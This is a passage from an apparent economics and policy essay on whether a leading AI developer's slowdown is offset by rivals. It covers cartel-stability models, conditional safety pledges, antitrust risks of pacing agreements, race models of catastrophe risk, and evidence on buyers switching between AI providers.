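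His remark appears in d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, which reaches a more hopeful conclusion for coalitions. In their model, a coalition sets the price, outsiders take it as given, and every firm's costs rise as it produces more. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, after accounting for how the move would change the price. Outsiders always earn more than members, but at least one stable coalition always exists if the number of firms is finite.

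In their worked example, the stable coalition has three members whenever the market has at least four firms. With five firms, each of the three members cuts its output by 23 percent, the two outsiders replace 29 percent of the total cut, and the price rises by 10 percent. Members earn 10 percent more than they would under full competition, and outsiders earn 21 percent more. A member that left would lower the price and earn only 8.5 percent more than under full competition, so members stay. An outsider that joined would earn 19 percent more instead of 21, so outsiders stay out.

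A three-firm coalition can succeed here because it sets the price first and the outsiders find it increasingly expensive to expand. In the Cournot example, coalitions of two out of three firms or three out of five would lose money. The order of moves alone can determine whether a cartel is stable. According to *Does cartel leadership facilitate collusion?*, when firms choose quantities in a one-period market, a stable cartel exists only if it moves first.

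A stable coalition may also achieve very little. In the same example with a hundred firms, the three members raise the price by about 0.02 percent, because firms stay in only if their leaving would noticeably lower the price. A few very large leaders might each meet that condition, but a small provider of open-weight models would not, so it has no commercial reason to join a pause, however much it benefits from one.

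This test of stability assumes that the other members keep to the joint cut when one leaves. In the three-leader example they probably would not. If one leader left, the remaining two would earn 800 dollars each, less than the 900 each would earn by giving up the cut. If they gave it up, the leader that left would also earn 900 instead of the 1,200 it earned as a member, so a leader that anticipates this has a reason to stay.

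### Pledges that depend on rivals

A conditional pledge makes that reason explicit. Suppose two leaders promise to hold back, but only if the third does too. The third can now earn 1,200 dollars by joining or 900 by refusing. If the two had promised unconditionally, it could have earned 1,600 by refusing. The condition makes joining worthwhile, but it also means that one defection, or a mistaken suspicion of one, can end the arrangement.

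Fear of a shared disaster can have a similar effect without any promise. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, two self-interested firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. A credible conditional pledge could help change those expectations.

Anthropic changed its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

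The change makes sense for a company that expects to pause alone. Distant rivals can replace little of what it withholds, but a close one can replace much of it, so the company no longer commits to pausing when the offset would be largest. But if every leader adopted the same condition, none would have to pause in a close race, even though a pause by all of them would have the smallest offset. The condition also gives rivals no reason to slow down. Anthropic no longer has to pause if a rival keeps up, whereas a promise to match rivals' restraint would reward them for holding back.

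OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of principles, contains an older conditional pledge about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the Charter does not specify which projects would qualify or what "close" means. The pledge could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it might not delay AGI, since OpenAI would be helping the project that was about to build it.

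The most prominent joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes its terms. Each company will set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. An internal team will check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator will examine them, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

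The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. It does not limit how fast the companies develop AI or how much they sell, so there is no joint cut for others to offset. Gan concludes from his model that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. The Accord could still reduce risk by making the companies' models safer. In principle, its auditors could also help a future pause last, since a conditional pledge works only if rivals can tell whether a company is keeping it. But the Accord does not require anyone to publish the audit results.

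### When a joint pause may be illegal

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to exchange such promises. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts interpret to mean only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects or hearing a justification. These include price fixing and "naked" output restrictions, which are agreements among competitors that do nothing except limit production. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

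An agreement to slow AI development could count as an output restriction because it limits the quantity, quality or pace of what competitors produce. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such agreements, a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a naked restraint.

Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and suitable precautions are in place. Alaga and Schuett offer four versions of the scheme, and the legal risks differ greatly between them.

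If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the legal risk is small because the companies have made no agreement. The risk is considerable if they sign a contract to pause together, since a court may well treat it as illegal per se. Each company could instead make a separate agreement with the same auditor, promising to pause when the auditor reports that any company's model has failed. This may still amount to a joint restriction on output, but the companies would have a better argument for the rule of reason. Courts have applied that rule where competitors must cooperate for a product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of the game. Companies that pause because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

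The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow capability development collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The companies would have a stronger defence for the second, but it also leaves each of them free to continue developing at full speed. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the leaders' own statements have put them in a difficult position. He says that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. In his view, the companies could have stressed common safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence.

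Existing antitrust exemptions offer limited help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers certain joint research and standard-setting, with courts judging what qualifies under the rule of reason, and Holland & Knight call its protection partial. Even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites. In his September essay, Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" to allow some kinds of coordination. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for either, a step that requires no agreement with competitors.

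Public support for a slowdown soon faced a legal test. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed it. It also cites the July statement in which senior employees of several companies described the pressure not to slow down alone.

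The plaintiffs object only to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company that decides on its own to slow down. Much may therefore depend on whether the endorsements amount to an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination, in which competitors merely adapt to each other's behaviour, as a violation of Section 1. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Sam Altman of OpenAI replied to Amodei that the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work on making its models trustworthy. His reply is consistent with each company acting alone, but it does not establish whether the companies agreed to anything.

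The law thus pushes leaders to decide separately, and the offset from separate decisions is highest when some leaders carry on. A legal requirement would let developers pause together without this problem, but only those it can reach.

### Does pacing protect the leaders' profits?

Some critics think the proposal is meant to raise profits. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called their request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, Clubic reports. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Other critics say any exemption would favour established companies over new entrants.

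The Cournot example gives some support to the cartel charge. If all three leaders limit their sales, their combined profit rises by a third, so they could have reason to do it even if they didn't care about safety. Slower research could also raise profits by sparing the leaders the expense of trying to outdo each other. The charge is much weaker when an important rival stays out. Two of three leaders would lose money by limiting their sales, and a single leader would lose even more. Restraint that continues under those conditions is better evidence of concern for safety, though a company might also hope to gain the trust of customers or regulators.

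A slowdown by the leaders would not clearly harm new entrants. In the dominant-firm model, smaller providers sell more, and at a higher price, when the leaders hold back. They may also find it easier to catch up if the leaders improve their models more slowly. The harm falls on buyers rather than competitors. A "moat" protecting the leaders would have to come from something else, such as expensive testing requirements that also apply to small providers, or a rule that lets the established companies decide who may develop advanced models.

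David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, answers critics of coordination on competition grounds. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, since there would be less of both after a disaster. He also invokes the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which can protect a restriction that serves a legitimate wider collaboration. This is a better reply than an appeal to good intentions, because the rule of reason concerns effects on competition. However, it needs evidence that the danger is serious and that the pause reduces it. The reduction would be hard to show if a leader outside the agreement soon released an equally dangerous model.

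Companies can also break the law by agreeing to limit what they do about safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they worked together on technology to reduce emissions but agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the antitrust division, sees a similar danger for AI developers if they agree not to deploy certain safety measures. Common standards would therefore be legally safer if they set a minimum and left each company free to do more.

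## Do rivals speed up or slow down when a leader slows its research?

When a leader sells less AI, the price rises and its rivals expand, but research has no such price. Developers racing to build a more capable system compete for the rewards of finishing first, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe that ruins them all. If a leader slows down, its rivals have a better chance of winning. They might speed up to take advantage of that, or become more careful because they now have more to lose.

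In economic models published in 2026, rivals of similar strength often slow down a little when a leader does, so the offset in research is negative. One leader's restraint still achieves much less than a limit that binds every leader, because the rivals continue most of their work.

### A prize and a shared danger

Gan used his model to argue that the White House Accord would not slow the race. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each leader chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and keeps that share constant throughout the period. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

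The first leader to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, worth Π, but a later one still has a chance. Each leader also has a business worth B that it keeps whether or not it wins. A catastrophe at any leader destroys everything for all of them. A leader therefore tries to maximise:

payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (B + chance of winning × Π)

Delay makes a catastrophe less likely because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for example, means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If every leader delays by one month, cumulative hazard falls by an amount V. If only one of N leaders does so, it falls by only V ÷ N, because each leader's research causes an equal part of the hazard.

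The delay also has two costs for that leader. Its payoff arrives a month later, which reduces its value by the monthly discount rate, r. Its chance of winning also falls, which costs it κ(N − 1)π ÷ N. Here κ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of everything the leaders have at stake together, or Π ÷ (Π + NB). A leader accepts the delay if V ÷ N is at least as large as the two costs combined. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that V must clear:

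V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan assumes three leaders, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize three times as large as B, which makes π one half. He sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a leader's odds against a rival by about 2.5. This makes the hurdle 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. The hurdle is only 0.25 percent under a common rule, because the rule takes the whole danger into account and all the leaders finish together, which leaves each one's chance of winning unchanged. Competing leaders therefore reject many delays they would accept if all had to delay.

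### When one of three leaders slows down

In Gan's baseline, three racing leaders each spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The best rule common to all three cuts the research share to 0.06 percent, which delays the finish to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. Such a small share is enough to finish in that time because the leaders' computing power doubles every six months. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the best share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent.

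If one leader adopts the 0.06 percent share on its own, the other two reduce their shares from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This drop in risk is 27 percent of the one the common rule achieves. The fraction is similar for milder restraint. If the leader cuts its share to 10 percent, its rivals reduce theirs to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent, a drop 30 percent as large as under a common 10 percent rule.

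The rivals slowed down too, so they did not offset the other 73 percent. If they had stayed at 50 percent, Gan's formula for the combined danger would put the risk at about 61 percent. The first leader's restraint removes 14 percentage points by itself, and the rivals' response removes about 4 more, so the offset in risk is roughly minus 30 percent. Almost all of the remaining danger comes from continuation, since two leaders are still racing at 35 percent.

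The effect on dates is even smaller. At a 35 percent share, Gan's formula for arrival times implies that the two rivals finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The restrained leader gives up more than four years to delay the first arrival by about two months, and that delay happens only because the rivals slow down in response.

The rivals slow down because each one's chance of winning rises from one third to nearly one half when the leader practically drops out. A developer that is more likely to win has more to lose from a catastrophe, and improving its odds further adds proportionally less to its payoff. But rivals also have a reason to speed up. A head start changes the outcome most when a contest is evenly balanced, so a rival whose chance rises towards one half can gain more from each month it saves.

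For a small slowdown among equal leaders, Gan shows that the first effect is stronger, and rivals slow down, if:

Π ÷ B > N(N − 2)

If the prize is smaller than this threshold, rivals speed up. With two leaders the threshold is zero, so a single rival always slows down. The threshold rises to three times B with three leaders, eight times B with four, and fifteen times B with five. The baseline prize is exactly three times B, so with three leaders, rivals would not react to a very small slowdown. They react to the large slowdown because it changes their chances so much. The same mathematics implies that when one of three equal leaders practically drops out, the other two slow down as long as the prize is larger than B.

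With the baseline prize, Gan's derivation implies that when a rival slows slightly, a developer speeds up if its own chance of winning is below one-third and slows down if its chance is higher. Restraint by a front-runner could therefore lead a weaker developer with a realistic chance of winning to speed up. The effect almost disappears for a developer with hardly any chance.

### More contenders, and a smaller danger

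The race speeds up as the number of leaders grows. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two leaders, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Two leaders would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 percent risk, while four or five would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk. With each additional leader, the others consider a smaller share of the danger they cause and have one more rival to take the prize from.

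These figures assume that total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of leaders. If each new leader adds danger of its own, leaders may reduce their research shares as their number grows, but total risk still rises with each additional leader in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five. Lasting restraint could therefore backfire if it allowed a smaller provider to reach the frontier and compete for the prize.

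*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, reaches a broadly similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they can expect to lose from achieving AGI. They list consolidation among the policies that could help in some circumstances. In Gan's model, each leader brings its own computing power, so his result does not depend on dividing a fixed pool.

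Gan took the 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also calculates a case in which racing carries a 25 percent risk. A common rule lowers that risk to 3.8 percent, so coordination can reduce risk by at most 21 percentage points, down from 69 in the 75 percent case. Racing leaders accept a month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 1.7 percent. That threshold is about seven times the one under the common rule, compared with 33 times in the 75 percent case.

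He gives no result for one leader's restraint in this case, but his formula allows an estimate. If one leader adopted the common rule's research share and its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 25 to about 19 percent. That is roughly 30 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The rivals would hardly react, because a head start matters much less in this version. When the danger is smaller, then, a leader acting alone achieves about the same share of the common rule's gain, but far fewer percentage points are at stake.

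### What publishing everything would change

In Gan's model, research slows down if every leader immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, although publishing is usually thought to speed research up by letting others build on it. The leaders then all work from the same frontier and finish at the same time, so none can improve its chance of winning by working faster. Governments grant patents to prevent a similar problem, in which inventors stop investing because competitors can copy the result.

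Publication also changes how each of the three leaders weighs the danger of speeding up. A leader working separately gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds. If publication gives the leaders a shared frontier, one leader's extra contribution brings everyone's finish forward by only a third as much as if all three contributed the same. Both the benefit and the danger are then divided by three, so the leader balances them as it would under a common rule.

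The average research share therefore falls to the same 0.06 percent. If the leaders no longer competed for the prize but still kept separate frontiers, they would choose a research share of 0.33 percent and face a 12 percent risk.

An open-weight release several months after a model is finished weakens the reason to race much less than complete and immediate sharing would, because the developer keeps a head start for those months. Publishing the weights also does not reveal everything the developer learned while making the model, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to hurry again. Foreign rivals can also use what it publishes, an effect that Gan leaves out of this model. His result therefore shows that complete and immediate sharing would weaken the leaders' reason to race, provided that no important rival benefits without taking part. It does not show that today's open-weight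 releases slow the leaders down.

### When two firms choose to pace

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said "I think so", and Amodei agreed. In Gan's model, leaders cannot make a pause depend on what their competitors do, because each chooses one research share and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any time in response to each other.

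In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger begins when the frontier passes the safety threshold described earlier. A firm that races gains one unit of capability a year. The threshold rises by g units a year, where g is between zero and one, and a firm that "paces" stays exactly at the threshold. Each unit a firm gains raises its profit by α (alpha), and each unit its rival gains lowers its profit by a smaller amount, β (beta). The model's summary measure of danger, the effective hazard, is the constant yearly hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as attractive as it is under the actual, rising danger.

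The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or pace.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the threshold rises by half a unit a year, α is 20 percent and β is 10 percent. Racing then gains half a unit a year more than pacing. If both firms race, their profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster (0.5 × β) than if both pace, so they prefer racing together when the hazard is below 5 percent and pacing together when it is above. But a firm that paces while its rival races loses 10 points of growth (0.5 × α). When the hazard is between 5 and 10 percent, each firm therefore paces if it expects the other to respond in kind, and races if it expects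 the other to race regardless.

A firm that is ahead may wait for its rival. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind always races, because catching up raises its profit and does not move the frontier. The firm ahead may race a little longer, then pause until either its rival or the safety threshold catches up. It gives up its lead because the rival, once it has caught up, has the same reason to fear a disaster, and both firms then advance only as fast as the threshold.

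A pause is worthwhile only if it changes what the rival does afterwards. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the rival will race whatever happens. Slowing down until the rival catches up is then worth 0.3396 for each unit of the firm's current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately, because the safe interval does not make up for the lost lead. A firm also keeps racing if the safety threshold is so far behind that waiting for it would take too long.

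Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, firms are more patient, or safety research progresses faster. Faster safety progress helps because a firm that paces then advances more quickly and gives up less by not racing. But in Gan's model, the leaders use part of an improvement in safety research to go faster, because safer development makes each month of delay less valuable. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75 to 63 percent, but the leaders then raise their research shares from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk ends up at 66 percent.

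### Hidden progress and distrust

A firm that secretly breaks a mutual slowdown gains (1 − g) units on its rival for every year it stays undetected. It keeps that lead after its rival finds out, because both firms then race at full speed.

The effect of secrecy on pacing depends on the danger. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however transparent the firms are. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay in detection, because racing is unattractive even with a lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the effective hazard is between the cutoffs, pacing survives only up to a maximum delay, provided that the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. In the invented example, if the hazard above the threshold is constant and the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, the maximum delay is about one year for a hazard of 5.5 percent and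 about two years for 6 percent. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, could shorten the delay in detection.

However, more transparency does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a version in which a firm that stops can never resume. This makes stopping riskier, and each firm would like the other to stop first. If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race until there is a disaster.

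The firms may also suspect each other of being the kind that never stops. If they trust each other little, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. If they trust each other moderately, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection can then make matters worse at first, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for that to happen. Being the first to stop becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. A leader that slows down publicly therefore does more to persuade its rivals if they already believe that the leader and other firms are capable of stopping.

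### When a foreign rival races on

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to its takeoff model. This country starts six months behind the leader and makes half as much progress in safety research. It always develops at full speed, whatever the leader does, and progresses both through its own research and by learning from the leader. Because it has less to learn as the gap narrows, it would need 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that stopped completely.

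The table shows the risk of a global catastrophe under several policies in the leading country. The main results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries, for example by using its advanced AI for defence. The last column drops this assumption, so the slower country remains dangerous until it also finishes.

| Leading country's policy | Risk from leading country | Risk from following country | Total risk | Total if danger continues after the first finish |
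|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 5% research and 25% safety throughout | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Research with older models only | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies make the leading country safer but raise the total risk. One is a risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk below a limit. The other requires researchers to use models from a fixed number of months earlier, which weakens AI's contribution to AI research. Without the trailing country, the ceiling would lower the risk from 75 to 65 percent, and requiring older models would lower it to 68 percent.

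Both policies cause most of their delay late in the takeoff period, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the following country time to get close, so it adds its own danger for longer. An early pause works better because the leading country builds up safety knowledge before the dangerous stage and then moves through that stage quickly.

Under the ceiling, the risk from the following country rises by 34 percentage points, even though that country works no harder, while the risk from the leading country falls by only 18. Measured by risk, the offset is well over 100 percent. This offset is not continuation, because without the ceiling the leading country would have finished sooner and ended the danger from both countries. Under the 12-month pause, the risk from the following country falls slightly, so the offset is negative.

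This reversal depends heavily on the assumption that the first finish ends the danger. If it doesn't, a full-speed race carries a total risk of 99 percent, and neither the ceiling nor the use of older models raises it. But the 12-month pause then lowers it by only five percentage points. The case for slowing down while a foreign rival races therefore depends less on whether the rival speeds up than on when the delay occurs and what happens after the leading country finishes.

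A foreign rival also limits how far the leading country's developers can slow their research. If they adopt the 0.06 percent research share that was best among domestic leaders, the other country overtakes them after about 14 months. To keep the lead to the end, they need a constant share of at least 0.85 percent. With safety research at its usual 5 percent, the risk is 72 percent at that share and 57 percent at a share of 2.5 percent.

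### How much weight the models can bear

Gan describes his numbers as illustrative. The 18-month takeoff period and the 75 percent risk are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and he chose the 50 percent research share himself. He then set κ, the importance of a head start, at whatever value makes the leaders choose that share. The model is therefore not independent evidence that real developers compete for a prize as intensely as it assumes.

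The method also fails if the risk is below about 12 percent. No value of κ then produces a race at 50 percent, because the leaders would go faster than that even if speed did not affect their chance of winning. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these do not cover a full-speed takeoff, which he expects to be more dangerous than average. Still, anyone who accepts such low figures for a full-speed takeoff cannot use his estimate that rivals slow down to 35 percent.

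Another limitation is that Gan holds research shares fixed, so leaders cannot race at first and become careful near the end, nor can they speed up when they see a rival falling behind. In his two-country model, the following country does not choose its speed. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do respond to each other, but their model has only two firms and uses a simple formula for profits. None of these results is a forecast of what a particular company would do.

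Current income also matters, but the leaders in Gan's model ignore what they earn from customers during the takeoff period. A leader that cut research from 50 to 0.06 percent of its computing power could use about 95 percent to serve customers, up from 45 percent. It might then sell more AI services at lower prices. Slower research could therefore reduce the fringe's sales in the short run. In the dominant-firm model, by contrast, the fringe's sales rise when the leaders cut their services. The extra income would also make restraint easier for a leader to afford, at least until its models fell behind.

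In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and asked them to choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of ending it.

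The experiment did not confirm its main prediction. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk of a setback was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns among 338 players. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

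Both patterns suggest that a leader's restraint could lead its rivals to take fewer risks, since they would see the leader make a safe choice and would be less far behind. But the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. Each player's unsafe choices also endangered only that player's own winnings, so the experiment tests how people respond to competition but not the fear of a shared disaster that the economic models rely on.

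None of the models includes a true fringe of small competitors. In Gan's model, the leaders all have the same technology and compete for the same prize, and the following country is a large power with its own research programme. A small open-weight provider may have no realistic chance of winning the prize and may never advance the frontier. Such a provider has little reason to speed up when a leader slows down, or to slow down for fear of a disaster that its own work would hardly affect. Its pace depends more on customer revenue and on what it can learn from the leaders.

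## How readily do buyers turn to open-weight and smaller providers?

When leading developers hold back, smaller providers gain revenue only if buyers turn to them. Few buyers leave a leader over a modest price difference, although some now send routine work to cheaper models. Customers must go elsewhere or do without if a leader turns them away, but they can stay if it only stops improving its model. Nearly all the public evidence comes from one marketplace with about one percent of the market, so it shows the direction of these effects more reliably than their size.

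### Four measures of buyers' response

Discussions of switching often confuse four quantities. The elasticity of total demand (d in the dominant-firm formula) is the percentage fall in the use of all AI when every price rises by one percent. The elasticity facing one model is the percentage fall in that model's use when only its price rises by one percent. The diversion ratio is the share of this lost use that goes to a given rival. The response to quality is the change in a model's use when it gets better or worse at the same price.

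Suppose five models sell 200 units each. One of them raises its price by one percent and loses 8 units, of which 6 go to the other four models and 2 are no longer bought from anyone. This model's demand elasticity is 4, and 75 percent of its lost sales go to rivals. If all five raise their prices by one percent, the switches between them cancel out and total sales fall by 10 units out of 1,000, so d is 1. Mistakenly using 4 for d in the offset formula would reduce the predicted offset in the main dominant-firm example from 29 to 9 percent.

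The formula needs d because the restraint it describes raises the price for everyone. If a leader withdraws a single model, the diversion ratio is a more direct measure. If the leader stops improving its models, the offset depends on how buyers respond to quality.

### What prices reveal about demand

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of AI models. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), several of whose authors work at OpenRouter, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the marketplace. In the trend across models, a price 10 percent lower goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. If total demand responded to price this weakly, its elasticity, d, would be about 0.06, and the fringe in the dominant-firm example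 would replace 87 percent of what the leaders withhold.

The trend line can't be read that way because it compares different models. In the same data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as a small model from the Chinese developer Qwen, and customers used it roughly 9,000 times as much. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price. Even a comparison between equally good models would give the price elasticity of demand for a single model, not d.

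Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, came closer to a causal estimate. Any company with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so many providers offer the same model at different prices. Using more than 32,000 daily observations from OpenRouter, they measured how a provider's sales of a model changed when its price moved relative to other providers' prices for that model. A 1 percent higher price was associated with 1.11 percent less use. When they controlled only for the date and for features such as speed, and so compared different models, the figure was half as large, at 0.55 percent, which shows how much differences in quality can distort the estimate.

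The estimate of 1.11 still measures movement between providers. Demirer and colleagues note that the elasticity of total demand, d, must be smaller, since a buyer who leaves one provider for another is still using AI. In the dominant-firm example, the offset would be 26 percent if d were 1.11 and 44 percent if d were 0.5. Because a smaller d implies a larger offset, the estimate suggests a minimum for the offset from a given fringe, but no maximum.

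That minimum is uncertain, since the statistical margin of error alone puts the elasticity anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. Providers may also raise their prices when demand is strong, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. But OpenRouter's software chooses the provider for many users, partly on price, so part of the measured response comes from the software rather than from buyers. An elasticity near one is surprisingly low for sellers of the same model, and may mean that many users rarely compare providers.

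Buyers may respond more strongly to price over several years than in the short term, because firms need time to find uses for AI. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. He sees the industry's growth as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. But models also improved over those 18 months, and OpenRouter attracted new customers, so it is unclear how much of the growth was due to price.

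More elastic demand would reduce the offset in the long run, but the fringe can also expand more easily when it has time to add chips, which would increase the offset. In the example, if the demand elasticity d rose from 0.5 to 2 and the fringe supply elasticity rose from 0.5 to 10, the offset would increase from 17 to 50 percent.

### Where a leader's customers go

The best evidence on diversion comes from the days around new releases. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped sharply, while use of competing models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, quickly became more popular than the models it seemed likely to replace, but none of them lost users at the same time, so it appeared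 to expand the market.

Demirer and colleagues later found the same pattern for Claude 4 Sonnet, whose gains closely matched its predecessor's losses. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model levelled off as use of Google's more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro grew, so Gemini may have taken some business from rivals.

If these patterns also hold in reverse, open-weight and smaller providers would gain little when a leader withholds a new model, because most of the people who would have moved to Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, would have kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the leader withdrew both models, more of its customers would have to go to another company. Withholding a cheap model like Gemini 2.0 Flash might mainly prevent new use, though some of those users might have found another cheap model.

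Neither study can rule out that something else changed in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues say the ideal experiment would give a random group of users access to a model and deny it to others, but they didn't have one. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 was closer to a test of what happens when a model is withdrawn than any of these releases.

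Many business customers have little experience with a second model. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms using models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service used more than one in a given month by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier. Most of those firms still sent over 90 percent of their use to a single model. Since OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, even a firm with two models often depended on one developer. Fradkin found much more variety within popular coding apps on OpenRouter, but an app's users can choose different models, so individual users may still have no tested alternative.

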